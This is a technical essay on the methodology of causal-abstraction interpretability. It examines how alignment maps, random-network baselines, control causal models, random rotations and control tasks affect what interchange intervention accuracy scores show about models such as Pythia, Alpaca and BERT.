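The map must have learned something general to reach 80%. It couldn't have relied on a lookup table, because the objects are random vectors of real numbers and practically every object in the test set was new to it. Most likely the map itself learned to test for equality and to write the result in a form that the random upper layers turn into the right answer. It could run this test because a random layer still contains nearly all the information in the input.

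The third causal model was an exception. Its only variable is a copy of the first object, w, and everything else happens in a single step. IIA stayed near 50% for all three maps on the trained network, although a suitable map should exist if the theorem's assumptions hold at least approximately. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA did not exceed 55% even on the 1,280,000 training interventions. When they cut the training set to 1,000 interventions, the map reached more than 99% on it. The map could memorise 1,000 cases but was too small to learn the general function.

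That function is difficult because the causal model's answer depends on whether the source's w equals the base's x. The network has never compared these two objects, so the map has to compare them using what remains of them in the activations. Sutter and colleagues found that this information was still there, since no two of 1,280,000 random inputs gave the same activations. But the network pushes inputs with the same two equality values very close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two such inputs was 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose equality values differed. In the raw inputs, the same two distances differed by only a factor of about two. Training had made the exact identity of w hard to recover, which kept the map from fitting one wrong causal model to this network, though a larger map might still fit it.

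### Untrained language models

The second set of experiments used indirect object identification. The model reads about two people, one of whom then gives or says something to the other. It has to name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana".

The causal model has one variable, the order of the names. In the order ABBA, as in the mango example, the second person named is the giver, and the causal model outputs the first name. In the order ABAB, it outputs the second name. Replacing the variable's value for the mango sentence with its value for an ABAB sentence changes the causal model's output to "Kristi". Only the first tokens of the two names count as possible answers, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

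Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, making the swaps on half of the coordinates in the middle layer. Only the two larger models ever learned the task, yet the non-linear map reached perfect IIA on untrained copies of all four. After training, the two smaller models scored lower than their untrained copies, which serve as the random-model baseline. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models become saturated late in training, when their activations all point in similar directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

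For the 410M model, they also tracked IIA through training. The model begins to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight reversible layers had nearly perfect IIA at every step from the start. A map with four layers came close but dipped at step 1,000, when the model may mostly be predicting common words and ignoring the context. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training, and the orthogonal map came close only in the fully trained model.

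A baseline can come out too low if the alignment map is trained too briefly. Sutter and colleagues report that IIA often stayed low for a long time during training and then jumped. On the untrained 31M model, the training loss was flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then fell suddenly. Training took about 7,800 steps, which is two passes through a million interventions in batches of 256. If the researchers had trained for only three quarters as many steps, they would have stopped before the loss fell and probably reported a reassuringly low baseline.

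Of five versions of the 410M model trained from different seeds, one never learned the task. Another learned it, but Sutter and colleagues could not find a map that aligned with it. They attribute the failed alignment to the map's training, which they had not tuned extensively. That is plausible, but it means a low score under a non-linear map is weak evidence that a variable is absent.

### Names the map had not seen

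In these experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and test sets, but the names did. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410M model with separate sets of names, and the result for the untrained model changed completely. Even the complex map found no alignment that worked on the new names. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the orthogonal map reasonably good. (The main text describes the failure as if it applied to alignment maps in general, but the detailed results show it only for the untrained model.)

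A likely explanation is that in a random model, the activations a name produces as input are unrelated to the activations that would make the model output that name, so the map has to learn the connection separately for every name. A trained model has already learned to output a name it has read, so the map only has to change which of the two names the model picks.

The perfect scores on random language models therefore depended on names that occurred in both sets, which substantially qualifies the paper's main result. But this finding comes from one task and one layer of a single model size, so it doesn't show that testing with new names would expose every overly flexible map.

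### Would linear maps be enough?

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues advise this when there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly, and their results offer some support. On the 410M model, the orthogonal map's IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did, while the eight-layer map's IIA hardly changed. They admit they can't turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. The orthogonal map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

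Their later work on parasite features weakens the case for linear maps further. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem there, about linear maps that can stretch the axes. It requires one direction in the activations that separates the inputs into two classes and another that steers the output. Suppose the map multiplies differences along the first direction by a factor $c$ and adds them to the second. The theorem's main condition amounts to saying that a suitable factor exists:

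$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}<c<\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}$$

The left side makes $c$ large enough that a swap between classes changes the output. Inputs from different classes lie at least $2\delta_{\text{disc}}$ apart, and the swap may have to move the steering coordinate from as far as $\varepsilon_{\max}$ on the wrong side of zero to the threshold $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ on the other. The right side keeps $c$ small enough that a swap within a class doesn't change the output. Inputs in the same class differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$, and every input is at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ from either threshold. For example, suppose the classes lie at least 1 unit on either side of zero, with a spread of 0.2. If the steering coordinates are between 2 and 3 in absolute value and the thresholds are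 at 1 and −1, any factor between 2 and 5 works.

The condition requires tight, well-separated clusters, which are common in trained networks. Sutter and colleagues easily found more examples. In one, the signal for a carry in addition changed the sum by amounts other than 10. In another, they used whether a sentence was about food or entertainment to control the model's predicted sentiment.

Requiring the map to be linear is still a real restriction. The unrestricted theorem needs little more than activations that differ from input to input, while the linear one needs the activations to already contain a direction that encodes the variable and another that controls the output. High IIA under a linear map is therefore evidence that the variable is easy to read from the activations and that something at the same site controls the output, but it doesn't show whether the network connects the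 two in normal operation.

The restriction matters more if networks often store variables in non-linear ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The clearest non-linear example they cite comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A model trained on the board game Othello is a more disputed case. But a search that uses only linear maps is unlikely to find such variables, so the lack of known examples is partly a result of the method. Sutter and colleagues found a parasitic alignment for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but they point out that this doesn't rule out a genuine non-linear representation.

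### Would testing on new inputs be enough?

Another response is to accept any map that works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues think generalisation should play a crucial role. The test with new names shows its value, because the same non-linear method scored perfectly on the trained model and failed on the untrained one.

Testing on new inputs can't detect a map that has learned to compute the variable itself. In the hierarchical equality task, the inputs were always new, yet the map still exceeded 80% on an untrained network. Equality is a simple function that a small neural network can learn, and once the map has learned it, it will work on any pair of vectors. By contrast, the connection between thousands of names and their output tokens in a random model is arbitrary, so it doesn't carry over to new names.

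Generalisation is therefore most informative when the test inputs differ from the training inputs in a way that can be handled only by using what the network has learned. For a language model, the test inputs can contain new names. An equivalent is harder to find for a small network trained on random vectors, because it has learned nothing beyond the rule itself.

### Accuracy against complexity

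A researcher can also report how IIA changes as the map becomes more flexible, instead of choosing one map. If a rotation is enough to align a variable with the trained network but the untrained network requires eight reversible layers, that difference is more informative than either network's IIA alone. The results for the 410M model roughly follow this pattern.

The same idea came up earlier in work on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the variable itself, just as an alignment map can. Researchers proposed several remedies, including Hewitt and Liang's tasks with arbitrary labels (2019). Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to give the shortest possible description of the data. According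 to Sutter and colleagues, the debate over probes was never settled, and they know of no principled way to settle it for alignment maps either. The dilemma in their title is that researchers may miss variables if they use only linear maps, but have no agreed limit on a map's complexity if they allow non-linear ones.

Part of the difficulty is that complexity has no obvious unit. Pythia-410M has 1,024 activations per token, so a rotation has about 524,000 free parameters. The reversible maps used a hidden size of 64, so if $F$ and $G$ each have a single hidden layer, a one-layer reversible map has only about 131,000 weights. It is the simpler map by parameter count, yet it reached perfect IIA on the trained model, while the rotation only came close. Counting layers ranks the reversible maps sensibly, but it doesn't allow a comparison with rotations.

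Plotting the curve for both the trained and the untrained network avoids some of this, because the comparison at each point uses the same map. It also shows where the method can no longer distinguish the two networks. For the 410M model with shared names, eight layers are clearly past that point. The researcher still has to decide how large a gap counts as evidence, and training the map can fail on either network.

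### Flexibility outside the map

The choice of site can also become too flexible, as the alignment map can. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automated this choice with a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output configures another computation. The hypernetwork, a transformer, finds the token positions where the target model represents a concept and constructs the features to swap there. This removes the compute-intensive search over positions in ordinary DAS. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS gave the best results at the time on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others.

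HyperDAS raises the same concern as reversible maps, but limiting the shape of the map wouldn't address it. Its transformer selects where to intervene and which features to swap, so it could compute part of the answer and pass it to the target model through those choices. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that HyperDAS, like any powerful interpretability method, might inject new information into the target model, and they describe design decisions meant to reduce the risk.

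A high RAVEL score can't show whether those decisions were enough, because a hypernetwork that injected exactly the requested attribute would also leave the others unchanged. A more direct check would be to retrain the hypernetwork from scratch on a Llama3-8B with random weights and test it on entities it had not seen in training. If it still changed the right attributes, the information would have to come from the hypernetwork.

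## Causal models that are wrong on purpose

A researcher can also keep the network and the alignment map and change the hypothesis. The researcher then searches the same trained network for the variables of a control causal model, which solves the task in a way the researcher believes the network doesn't use. If the control reaches the same IIA as the researcher's own causal model, the score gives no reason to prefer either. This comparison avoids the main weakness of random networks, because the trained network has normal activations and gives varied, confident answers.

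A control causal model has to solve the task on ordinary inputs. Suppose a control for hierarchical equality outputs "true" only when both pairs match. It is wrong whenever neither pair matches, which is a quarter of the time if each pair matches half the time. The trained network gets those inputs right, so it disagrees with the control even when the base and the source are the same input and the swap changes nothing. A low IIA would then show only that the control can't do the task. The absurd rule that ties verbs to gender has the same defect, but the search succeeded anyway, which makes that result more striking.

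A control can also be too similar to the hypothesis. A control that only renames the hypothesis's variables predicts the same answer after every swap, so it must get the same score. Wu and colleagues saw no point in testing such models. A useful control predicts the same answer as the hypothesis on every ordinary input but a different answer after many swaps.

### Three accounts of hierarchical equality

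Geiger and colleagues tested three causal models of hierarchical equality, all of which solve the task. The table gives the best IIA from three seeds, for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight rotated dimensions per variable.

| Causal model | Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | whether w = x, whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
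| Left equality | whether w = x | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| First argument | a copy of w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In the first layer, the copy of w scores about the same as a constant answer. DAS therefore can't make this layer fit just any algorithm that solves the task, which is the main thing to check when interpreting the 1.00 score. In the third layer, all three causal models score about 0.50, so the control adds no information.

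A network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so the left-equality model is not really a rival to the model with both. Its score of 0.90 is too low. The search for both equalities included swaps of the left one alone, and it found eight dimensions that got nearly all of those swaps right. If Geiger and colleagues used the same trained network for both searches, the search for left equality could have found those eight dimensions too, but its best seed gave a worse result. A difference of 0.10 between the scores of two causal models can therefore come from the search rather than the network.

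### How far apart two causal models can be

The score of 0.52 is close to what we should expect from a network that computes left equality perfectly. After a swap from source $s$ into base $b$, the two causal models give these answers:

$$\text{left equality: } (w_s=x_s)=(y_b=z_b)\qquad\text{first argument: } (w_s=x_b)=(y_b=z_b)$$

The left-equality and first-argument models agree exactly when $w_s=x_s$ and $w_s=x_b$ are both true or both false. If objects from different inputs never match, $w_s=x_b$ is always false, so the models agree exactly when the source's left pair doesn't match. If half of the source left pairs match, a network that perfectly implements left equality scores 50% under the first-argument model.

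This calculation assumes that the swap replaces the whole variable, but a search could reach higher agreement by replacing half of it. In Geiger's hand-built network, four neurons hold the differences between w and x, and the objects match when all four are zero. If a swap replaces only two of them, the network outputs a match only when the base pair and the source pair both match, which happens a quarter of the time. The first-argument model never predicts a match, so it agrees with the network on 75% of swaps, although the network still doesn't represent w itself.

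Better test data removes this shortcut. Suppose the source's w equals the base's x in half of the pairs, independently of which objects match within each input. The control's answer then depends on whether those two objects match, which a network storing only the equalities within each input does not encode, so no swap can beat 50%. The data in these experiments probably did contain such matches. Without them, the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained could easily have exceeded 55%, but they never did.

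The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let $d$ be the share of test swaps on which the hypothesis and the control predict different answers. On all the other swaps, the network agrees with both or with neither, so for any one alignment

$$\left|\,\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{hypothesis}}-\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{control}}\,\right|\le d.$$

If both searches use the same pairs and the same number of dimensions, the search for the control can always use the alignment that works for the hypothesis. When the hypothesis scores 1.00 and $d$ is 0.05, some alignment gives the control at least 0.95, however wrong the control is. A high control score is therefore alarming only if $d$ is large. For left equality and the first argument, $d$ is 0.50. In a network with 32 neurons per layer and 16 dimensions per variable, the two models scored 0.99 and 0.49, the largest gap that $d$ allows.

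Computing $d$ takes seconds because it requires only the two causal models, not the network. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, call essentially this quantity the interventional risk and show how large it can be when ordinary accuracy is perfect. They trained networks on images of three handwritten digits, where the first digit selected one of the other two and the network had to report whether the selected digit was at least 5. In some of the training sets, the ink colour always followed the digit's value. Networks trained on these images were 100% accurate on new images of the same kind. But they had learned to use the ink colour, so the intended causal model, which uses the digits' shapes, mispredicted 32% of the interventions that recoloured or replaced digits.

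### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues compared four rival causal models of how a large language model, Alpaca, judges whether a price lies between two bounds. They asked Alpaca to say "Yes" if the price was within the bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and "No" otherwise. All amounts were below 10 dollars, and the bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly. Each of the four causal models would solve the task perfectly.

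| Causal model | Intermediate variables | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | the same, and whether the price is below the upper bound | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | the mid-point of the two bounds | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | the two bounds together | 0.72 |

The models can predict different answers for the same base and source. Suppose the base has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer to both is "No". Swapping in the source's left-boundary variable changes the base's answer to "Yes", because the source's price is above its lower bound and the base's price is below its upper bound. Swapping in the source's bracket leaves the answer at "No", because 1.50 is not between 3.50 and 8.50. Swapping in the source's mid-point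 also leaves it at "No", because 1.50 is 4.50 away from that mid-point and half the width of the base's range is only 2.50.

The two boundary models had IIA that matched or exceeded the task accuracy of 0.85. IIA can exceed task accuracy when a swap happens to correct one of Alpaca's mistakes. Wu and colleagues concluded that the boundary models describe Alpaca's method accurately and that the other two don't.

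That conclusion applies to the sites they searched, which ran from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt and so came after the bounds. Replacing the embeddings of both bounds with those from the source would give Alpaca a new question, with the base's price and the source's bounds. Bracket identity would score about 0.85, the same as ordinary accuracy. Similarly, copying w is a perfect account of the input to the hierarchical equality network. A low score for either control means the network no longer holds the information in that form at that site, or the search failed to find it.

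If boundary checks succeed at a site and bracket identity fails, that is good evidence that the comparison with the bounds has already happened there. It is not evidence that the bracket was unavailable earlier, and Alpaca must have had access to both bounds to do the task.

### What a score of 0.72 can mean

The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 show less success than they appear to, because most of each score is the floor that a swap with no effect would reach. A middling price such as 5 dollars falls within most brackets, so replacing the bracket often leaves the right answer unchanged. If the amounts are drawn uniformly within the stated limits, a swap that does nothing agrees with bracket identity about 62% of the time, close to the 0.60 that Wu and colleagues measured with random rotations.

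A score of 0.72 is still almost halfway from 0.60 to the task accuracy of 0.85, but two other comparisons make it less impressive. Wu and colleagues report a score of 0.66 for always giving the most frequent answer. They also ran the search on the first layer of a randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, the architecture behind Alpaca, and reached an IIA of up to 0.69. These comparisons are rough because the balance of answers differs between causal models. But with 1,000 test examples, the standard error of a score near 0.7 is about 0.014, and 0.72 was the highest value from many combinations of layer, token and seed, so it could easily reflect very little structure.

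A causal model that is basically right can also get a middling score. When Wu and colleagues tested the left-and-right-boundary model on 1,000 examples that Alpaca gets wrong, its best IIA was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on examples that Alpaca gets right. Across layers and tokens, the scores on the wrong examples had a correlation of 0.84 with the original scores, so the researchers suspect that Alpaca uses the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the answer. The best IIA alone can't distinguish this result from the one for bracket identity, which was 0.72.

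Knowing which swaps succeed helps, because a score of 0.72 with a floor of 0.60 could mean that the causal model is perfect on 30% of pairs and no better than the floor on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a way to separate the inputs that the causal model explains from those it doesn't. The method treats each input as a point in a graph, connects two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and then searches for densely connected groups.

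The groups also need a control, because a causal model that explains nothing can still produce large ones. If a swap should leave the answers to two inputs unchanged, a swap that does nothing will connect them. Running the same procedure on a control causal model would show how large such groups can be.

Testing alignments on new prompts is another way to distinguish partial structure from luck. Wu and colleagues found that the left-boundary alignment scored 0.94 on the bracket it was trained on and 0.95 on a new one. For the left-and-right-boundary model, IIA was 0.83 both with irrelevant sentences before the prompt and with "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No". They report these tests only for the boundary models, but running them on bracket identity would have been informative too. The alignments in the random LLaMA fell to 0% on all of the robustness checks, so if bracket identity's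 0.72 held up on new prompts, partial structure would be the better explanation.

### Entailment in BERT

A control can also succeed when the researcher expects it to fail. In the experiment on BERT, Geiger and colleagues tested a causal model that stores whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Their control, identity of lexeme, stores only a word and leaves the comparison to the final step. The control reached an IIA of 0.96 in the layer where the entailment model reached 1.00.

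To split the entailment subspace into word identities, Geiger and colleagues kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one within that subspace to align half of its dimensions with a word. In BERT, this second search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of up to 0.98. When they used the same procedure in the hierarchical equality network to look for the first object, w, inside the subspace for left equality, it reached only 0.51. They concluded that the equality network had discarded the objects and kept only the relation between them, while BERT's apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" holding two word identities.

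The result for BERT is less certain than it looks. The paper's main text describes the rival as storing the word from the premise (the first sentence), while the appendix describes swaps of the word from the hypothesis (the second sentence). According to the appendix, the researchers avoided comparing words such as "car" and "tree", where the right answer is unclear, by choosing a new word that was more general or more specific than the premise word. They then formed a new pair with it and put that pair into a sentence template. The most natural reading is that the source kept the base's premise word.

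If so, these swaps can't distinguish the two causal models. For example, suppose the base compares "dog" with "mammal" and the source compares "dog" with "puppy". Swapping the relation gives "doesn't entail", because a dog need not be a puppy. Swapping the word makes the base compare "dog" with "puppy", which gives the same answer. The disagreement rate $d$ is then zero, so the rival has to score about as well as the entailment model even if BERT stores no words. The second rotation may have found the entailment relation again in a smaller space, which would not be surprising, since 64 dimensions were already enough for an IIA of 1.00.

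The two models would predict different outputs for a source that compares "animal" with "mammal". Swapping the relation gives "doesn't entail", because not every animal is a mammal. Swapping the word makes the base compare "dog" with "mammal", which gives "entails". If BERT still followed the word-identity model on such swaps, Geiger and colleagues' conclusion would be much stronger. They would also need to test each word separately, because the published score covers only one.

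### Choosing the controls

A control should have the same number of variables as the hypothesis, as well as the same search. Wu and colleagues found that aligning two variables at once slightly lowered scores at many positions, so a control with two variables would be at a disadvantage against a hypothesis with one.

Subspace size is harder to match fairly. A one-dimensional subspace can hold whether w equals x, which is a single yes-or-no value, but will usually lose most of w itself, which is a list of four numbers. Left equality scored 0.85 with one dimension per variable, so we could learn little from a low score for the copy of w at that size. Geiger and colleagues' comparison is convincing because the copy of w stayed near 0.50 even with eight dimensions. Researchers should run both causal models at several sizes and compare their best scores as well as their scores at equal size.

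The swaps should also change the answer equally often under both causal models. Hierarchical equality can also be computed by checking whether both pairs match, checking whether neither does, and answering "true" if either check succeeds. If this algorithm is the control and each pair matches half the time, replacing the result of the first check changes the answer in only 5 of 16 cases. A swap that does nothing therefore scores 0.69 under this control but 0.50 under left equality. Selecting inputs so that half of the swaps change the answer under each model makes both scores 0.50.

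Some tasks allow a floor close to zero. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a language model represents the carry when adding four-digit numbers. It matched pairs of problems so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer, and counted a swap as successful only if the model produced the whole expected answer. A swap that does nothing therefore always fails. The best alignments for two versions of the model scored 1.6% and 12.5% on new problems, too low to be mistaken for partial success.

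The choice of rival matters at least as much as these details. A far-fetched control, such as a copy of w, shows whether the search can fit anything, but it can't rule out the explanations a sceptical reader would propose. One such explanation for hierarchical equality is that the site already holds the final answer and nothing else. A causal model with the answer as its only variable predicts the source's answer after every swap. This model disagrees with left equality on half of all swaps, so the data can easily separate the two. It would also test whether the third layer holds only the answer.

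Researchers can make better use of the test set by choosing swaps on which the candidate models disagree. If there are only two possible answers, each of these swaps supports exactly one of any two models that disagree. Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure starts with a set of candidate causal models, runs an intervention on which they disagree, and discards those that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention, which took an average of 13.6 interventions per digit image. Their networks had one known unit for each digit, so the researchers didn't have to search for an alignment. The procedure may be much less reliable when the alignment has to be learned.

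Testing only the interventions on which the candidates disagree can't reveal a mistake they all share. Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrated this with networks that ignored the unit supposed to represent the first digit and used a separate path instead. Every candidate wrongly predicted that changing this unit would affect the output. Because they all agreed, the procedure never tested that prediction, and 97% of runs with the widest range of interventions ended with a false guarantee. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these errors. A test set for control causal models should therefore include some random swaps alongside the ones chosen to separate the candidates.

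Finally, researchers should list their controls before running any of them. Even a simple task has many possible solutions, and someone who tests ten rival causal models can report only the three that failed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested just some of the possible causal models for their task. That is unavoidable, but if researchers fix the list in advance and report every score, readers can see which alternatives the hypothesis has beaten and notice if an obvious one is missing.

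## Controls on the place, the rotation and the labels

Some controls keep the trained network and the causal model but change the rotation, the site where the search runs, or the search's training labels. These controls take less compute than training a second network, and they don't require a rival hypothesis.

### Random rotations

The control that takes the least compute replaces the trained rotation with a random one. The researcher swaps as many rotated dimensions as the trained alignment did and computes IIA. Wu and colleagues did this for Alpaca's price task, keeping the subspace sizes that their search had learned. At layer 10 and token position 75, where the boundary checks seemed to be complete, IIA for the left-and-right-boundary model was 0.83 with the trained rotation and 0.53 with a random one.

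Overall, random rotations scored about 0.50 for the two boundary models and 0.60 for mid-point distance and bracket identity. These scores don't mean that a random rotation finds half of a variable. In a wide layer, a random swap does very little. If it replaces $k$ of $d$ dimensions, the activations after the swap are, on average over all rotations,

$$\mathbb{E}[h^{*}]=h_b+\frac{k}{d}\,(h_s-h_b).$$

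Each aligned variable in Alpaca needed only 5–10% of the dimensions. Swapping a random set of dimensions of that size moves the activations 5–10% of the way from base to source on average, so Alpaca's answer will usually stay the same.

Keeping the answer is often correct. Let $f$ be the share of swaps that change the causal model's answer, and $a$ the network's accuracy on ordinary questions. If the network's mistakes are equally common on both kinds of swap, a swap with no effect scores

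$$\mathrm{IIA}_0=a(1-f)+(1-a)f.$$

The first term covers pairs where the network is right about the base and the answer should stay the same. The second covers pairs where the network is wrong about the base and the answer should change, so its wrong answer happens to match the expected one.

If half of the swaps change the answer, the baseline is 0.50 at any accuracy. For bracket identity with uniformly drawn amounts, the fraction of swaps that change the answer, $f$, is 0.38. With Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85, this gives a baseline of 0.58, close to the measured 0.60. The same calculation for the left boundary gives $f=0.32$ and a baseline of 0.63, well above the measured 0.50. Wu and colleagues therefore probably chose their boundary pairs so that about half of the swaps change the answer. Because the baseline depends on both the test pairs and the causal model, researchers have to measure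 it again whenever they change either.

A random rotation shows what a swap can achieve by luck. Wu and colleagues, however, trained the published rotation for three passes through 20,000 examples, kept the best checkpoint, and reported the best of three seeds. The rise from 0.53 to 0.83 shows that the training worked, but it would also have worked if the search had created the variable instead of finding it in the model.

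On the randomly initialised LLaMA-7B, for example, the trained search reached up to 0.69. A random rotation would presumably score close to zero there, because the network almost never answers "Yes" or "No". If a random rotation were the only baseline, this untrained network would show a larger gain than Alpaca did.

### Random subspaces of equal size

For a swap, a random rotation already selects a random subspace of the same size as the one being tested. Comparing against a random subspace is also useful when researchers delete part of the activations and measure how much accuracy the network loses, because deleting enough dimensions damages almost any network.

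*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) measured this damage in small networks with 128 dimensions per layer. One task was to track how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang trained a linear probe to read the depth, deleted the direction it used, and trained a new probe on what remained, repeating this until the probe failed or 100 directions were gone. Deleting the first 32 of these directions from a transformer's first layer removed 83% of its accuracy above chance, while deleting 32 random directions removed 4%. Deleting 100 directions removed 93%, compared with 59% for 100 random ones. Much of the larger deletion's effect therefore comes from its size, which the 93% figure alone would not show.

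The damage from a random deletion also depends on the task, so a random baseline from one task can't be reused for another. In Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, deleting 256 random directions removed 2% of the accuracy above chance on a task about odd and even counts, and 42% on the bracket task.

Equal size does not guarantee equal variance, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Jiang also compared single probe directions with random directions that had nearly the same variance. Deleting the random directions removed at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance, so the amount of variance deleted could not explain the larger losses from deleting probe directions.

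Low variance can also make a deletion look harmless. On the odd-even task, a pretrained Mamba model's activations varied no more along the probe direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe direction reduced performance by only 0.02%, while deleting a subspace of about 255 directions reduced it by 89%. For DAS, a trained rotation may similarly favour directions with high variance, since swapping them changes the activations more. A random subspace with matched variance would then be a fairer baseline than an ordinary random rotation.

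### Irrelevant sites

Wu and colleagues' control runs the full search on the token just before the price, where the variable should be absent. Unlike a random rotation, it therefore measures what training can achieve there. The control works only for the boundary models, because their variables depend on the price. Their IIA at this token should stay near the 0.50 floor.

Even for the boundary models, the site contains some useful information. Alpaca hasn't yet processed the source's price, but it has processed the source's lower bound, and a random price is more likely to exceed 1 dollar than 7 dollars. A search could transfer this information and score slightly above the floor.

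Using the same bounds in every prompt would remove the clue but make the control trivial. If two prompts are identical up to this token, their activations at the token are identical too, so swapping them changes nothing under any rotation. Even a search that could fit anything would score at the floor. A better design would keep the bounds fixed and begin each prompt with a different irrelevant sentence, so that the activations would differ between base and source without containing information about the price.

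The site must also be able to affect the answer. If it can't, the search will fail because its swaps have no influence, and the failure won't show whether the search can create variables. Researchers can test for influence by searching the same site for a variable it could contain, such as bracket identity. If that search succeeds and the boundary search fails, lack of influence is a poor explanation for the failure.

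Scores at other sites provide a weaker comparison. IIA for the boundary models was high at position 75 but dropped suddenly at positions 76 to 79. Wu and colleagues think Alpaca completes the checks around position 75 and later copies the results to the final token. The drop shows that the search can't produce a high score at every position, but the low scores may only reflect that those tokens have less effect on the output.

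### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers first used arbitrary labels to test probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech reads them from a language model's activations or learns the task on its own. Their control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears.

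For example, "run" might always get the tag "adjective". Its real tag depends on the sentence, since it is a noun in "a run" and a verb in "they run". The language model can't have learned the random tags from text, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

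A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

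### CausalGym

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) adapted control tasks to interventions. Their benchmark has 29 linguistic tasks with pairs of sentences that call for different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method gives one direction in the activations, and the researchers replace the value along that direction in one sentence (the base) with the value from the other (the source).

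They measure the effect with a log odds-ratio. If $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the right next words for the base and the source, $p$ gives the model's probabilities on the base before the swap, and $p^{*}$ gives them after it, the effect is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}\cdot\frac{p^{*}(y_s)}{p^{*}(y_b)}\right).$$

A swap with no effect scores 0. If the model assigns "is" four times the probability of "are", and the swap makes "are" four times as likely as "is", the ratio is 16 and its natural logarithm is 2.8.

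The control task replaces the right answers with "dog" and "give". In a task about gender, for example, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". Wu and colleagues had already found that they could steer a randomly initialised LLaMA towards these two words. Arora and colleagues calculated selectivity as the real effect minus the control effect. The table gives their averages over all tasks for four of the nine Pythia models they tested.

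| Model size | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe effect | Probe selectivity | Random direction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 | 0.02 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 | 0.03 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 | 0.01 |

DAS had by far the largest effects, but in models with 160M parameters or more it was less selective than linear probes. In the 1B model, its effect at the strongest sites averaged 10.74 and its selectivity was 3.34, so the control effect at those sites averaged at least 7.4. (This is a lower bound because Arora and colleagues calculated selectivity at every site and kept the largest value in each layer.) A random direction scored 0.03. With the random direction as the only baseline, almost all of the 10.74 would have looked like evidence about the model, but DAS could achieve most of it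 with two irrelevant words.

The control seriously tests only DAS, which makes the comparison with probes less fair than it looks. It keeps the two classes of sentence and changes only the words the model should produce for them. A linear probe is trained to separate the classes without using the model's output, so its direction is the same in both tasks. Because that direction was not trained to produce "dog" or "give", the probe passes almost automatically. DAS is trained on the output, so it does not have this advantage.

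DAS's task in this control also differs from that of Hewitt and Liang's probes, which have to memorise thousands of unrelated tags. DAS can use a real distinction, such as gender, and only has to connect it to new words. Its high control scores therefore show that it can create a connection between a variable and the output, as with parasite features, but not that it can create the variable.

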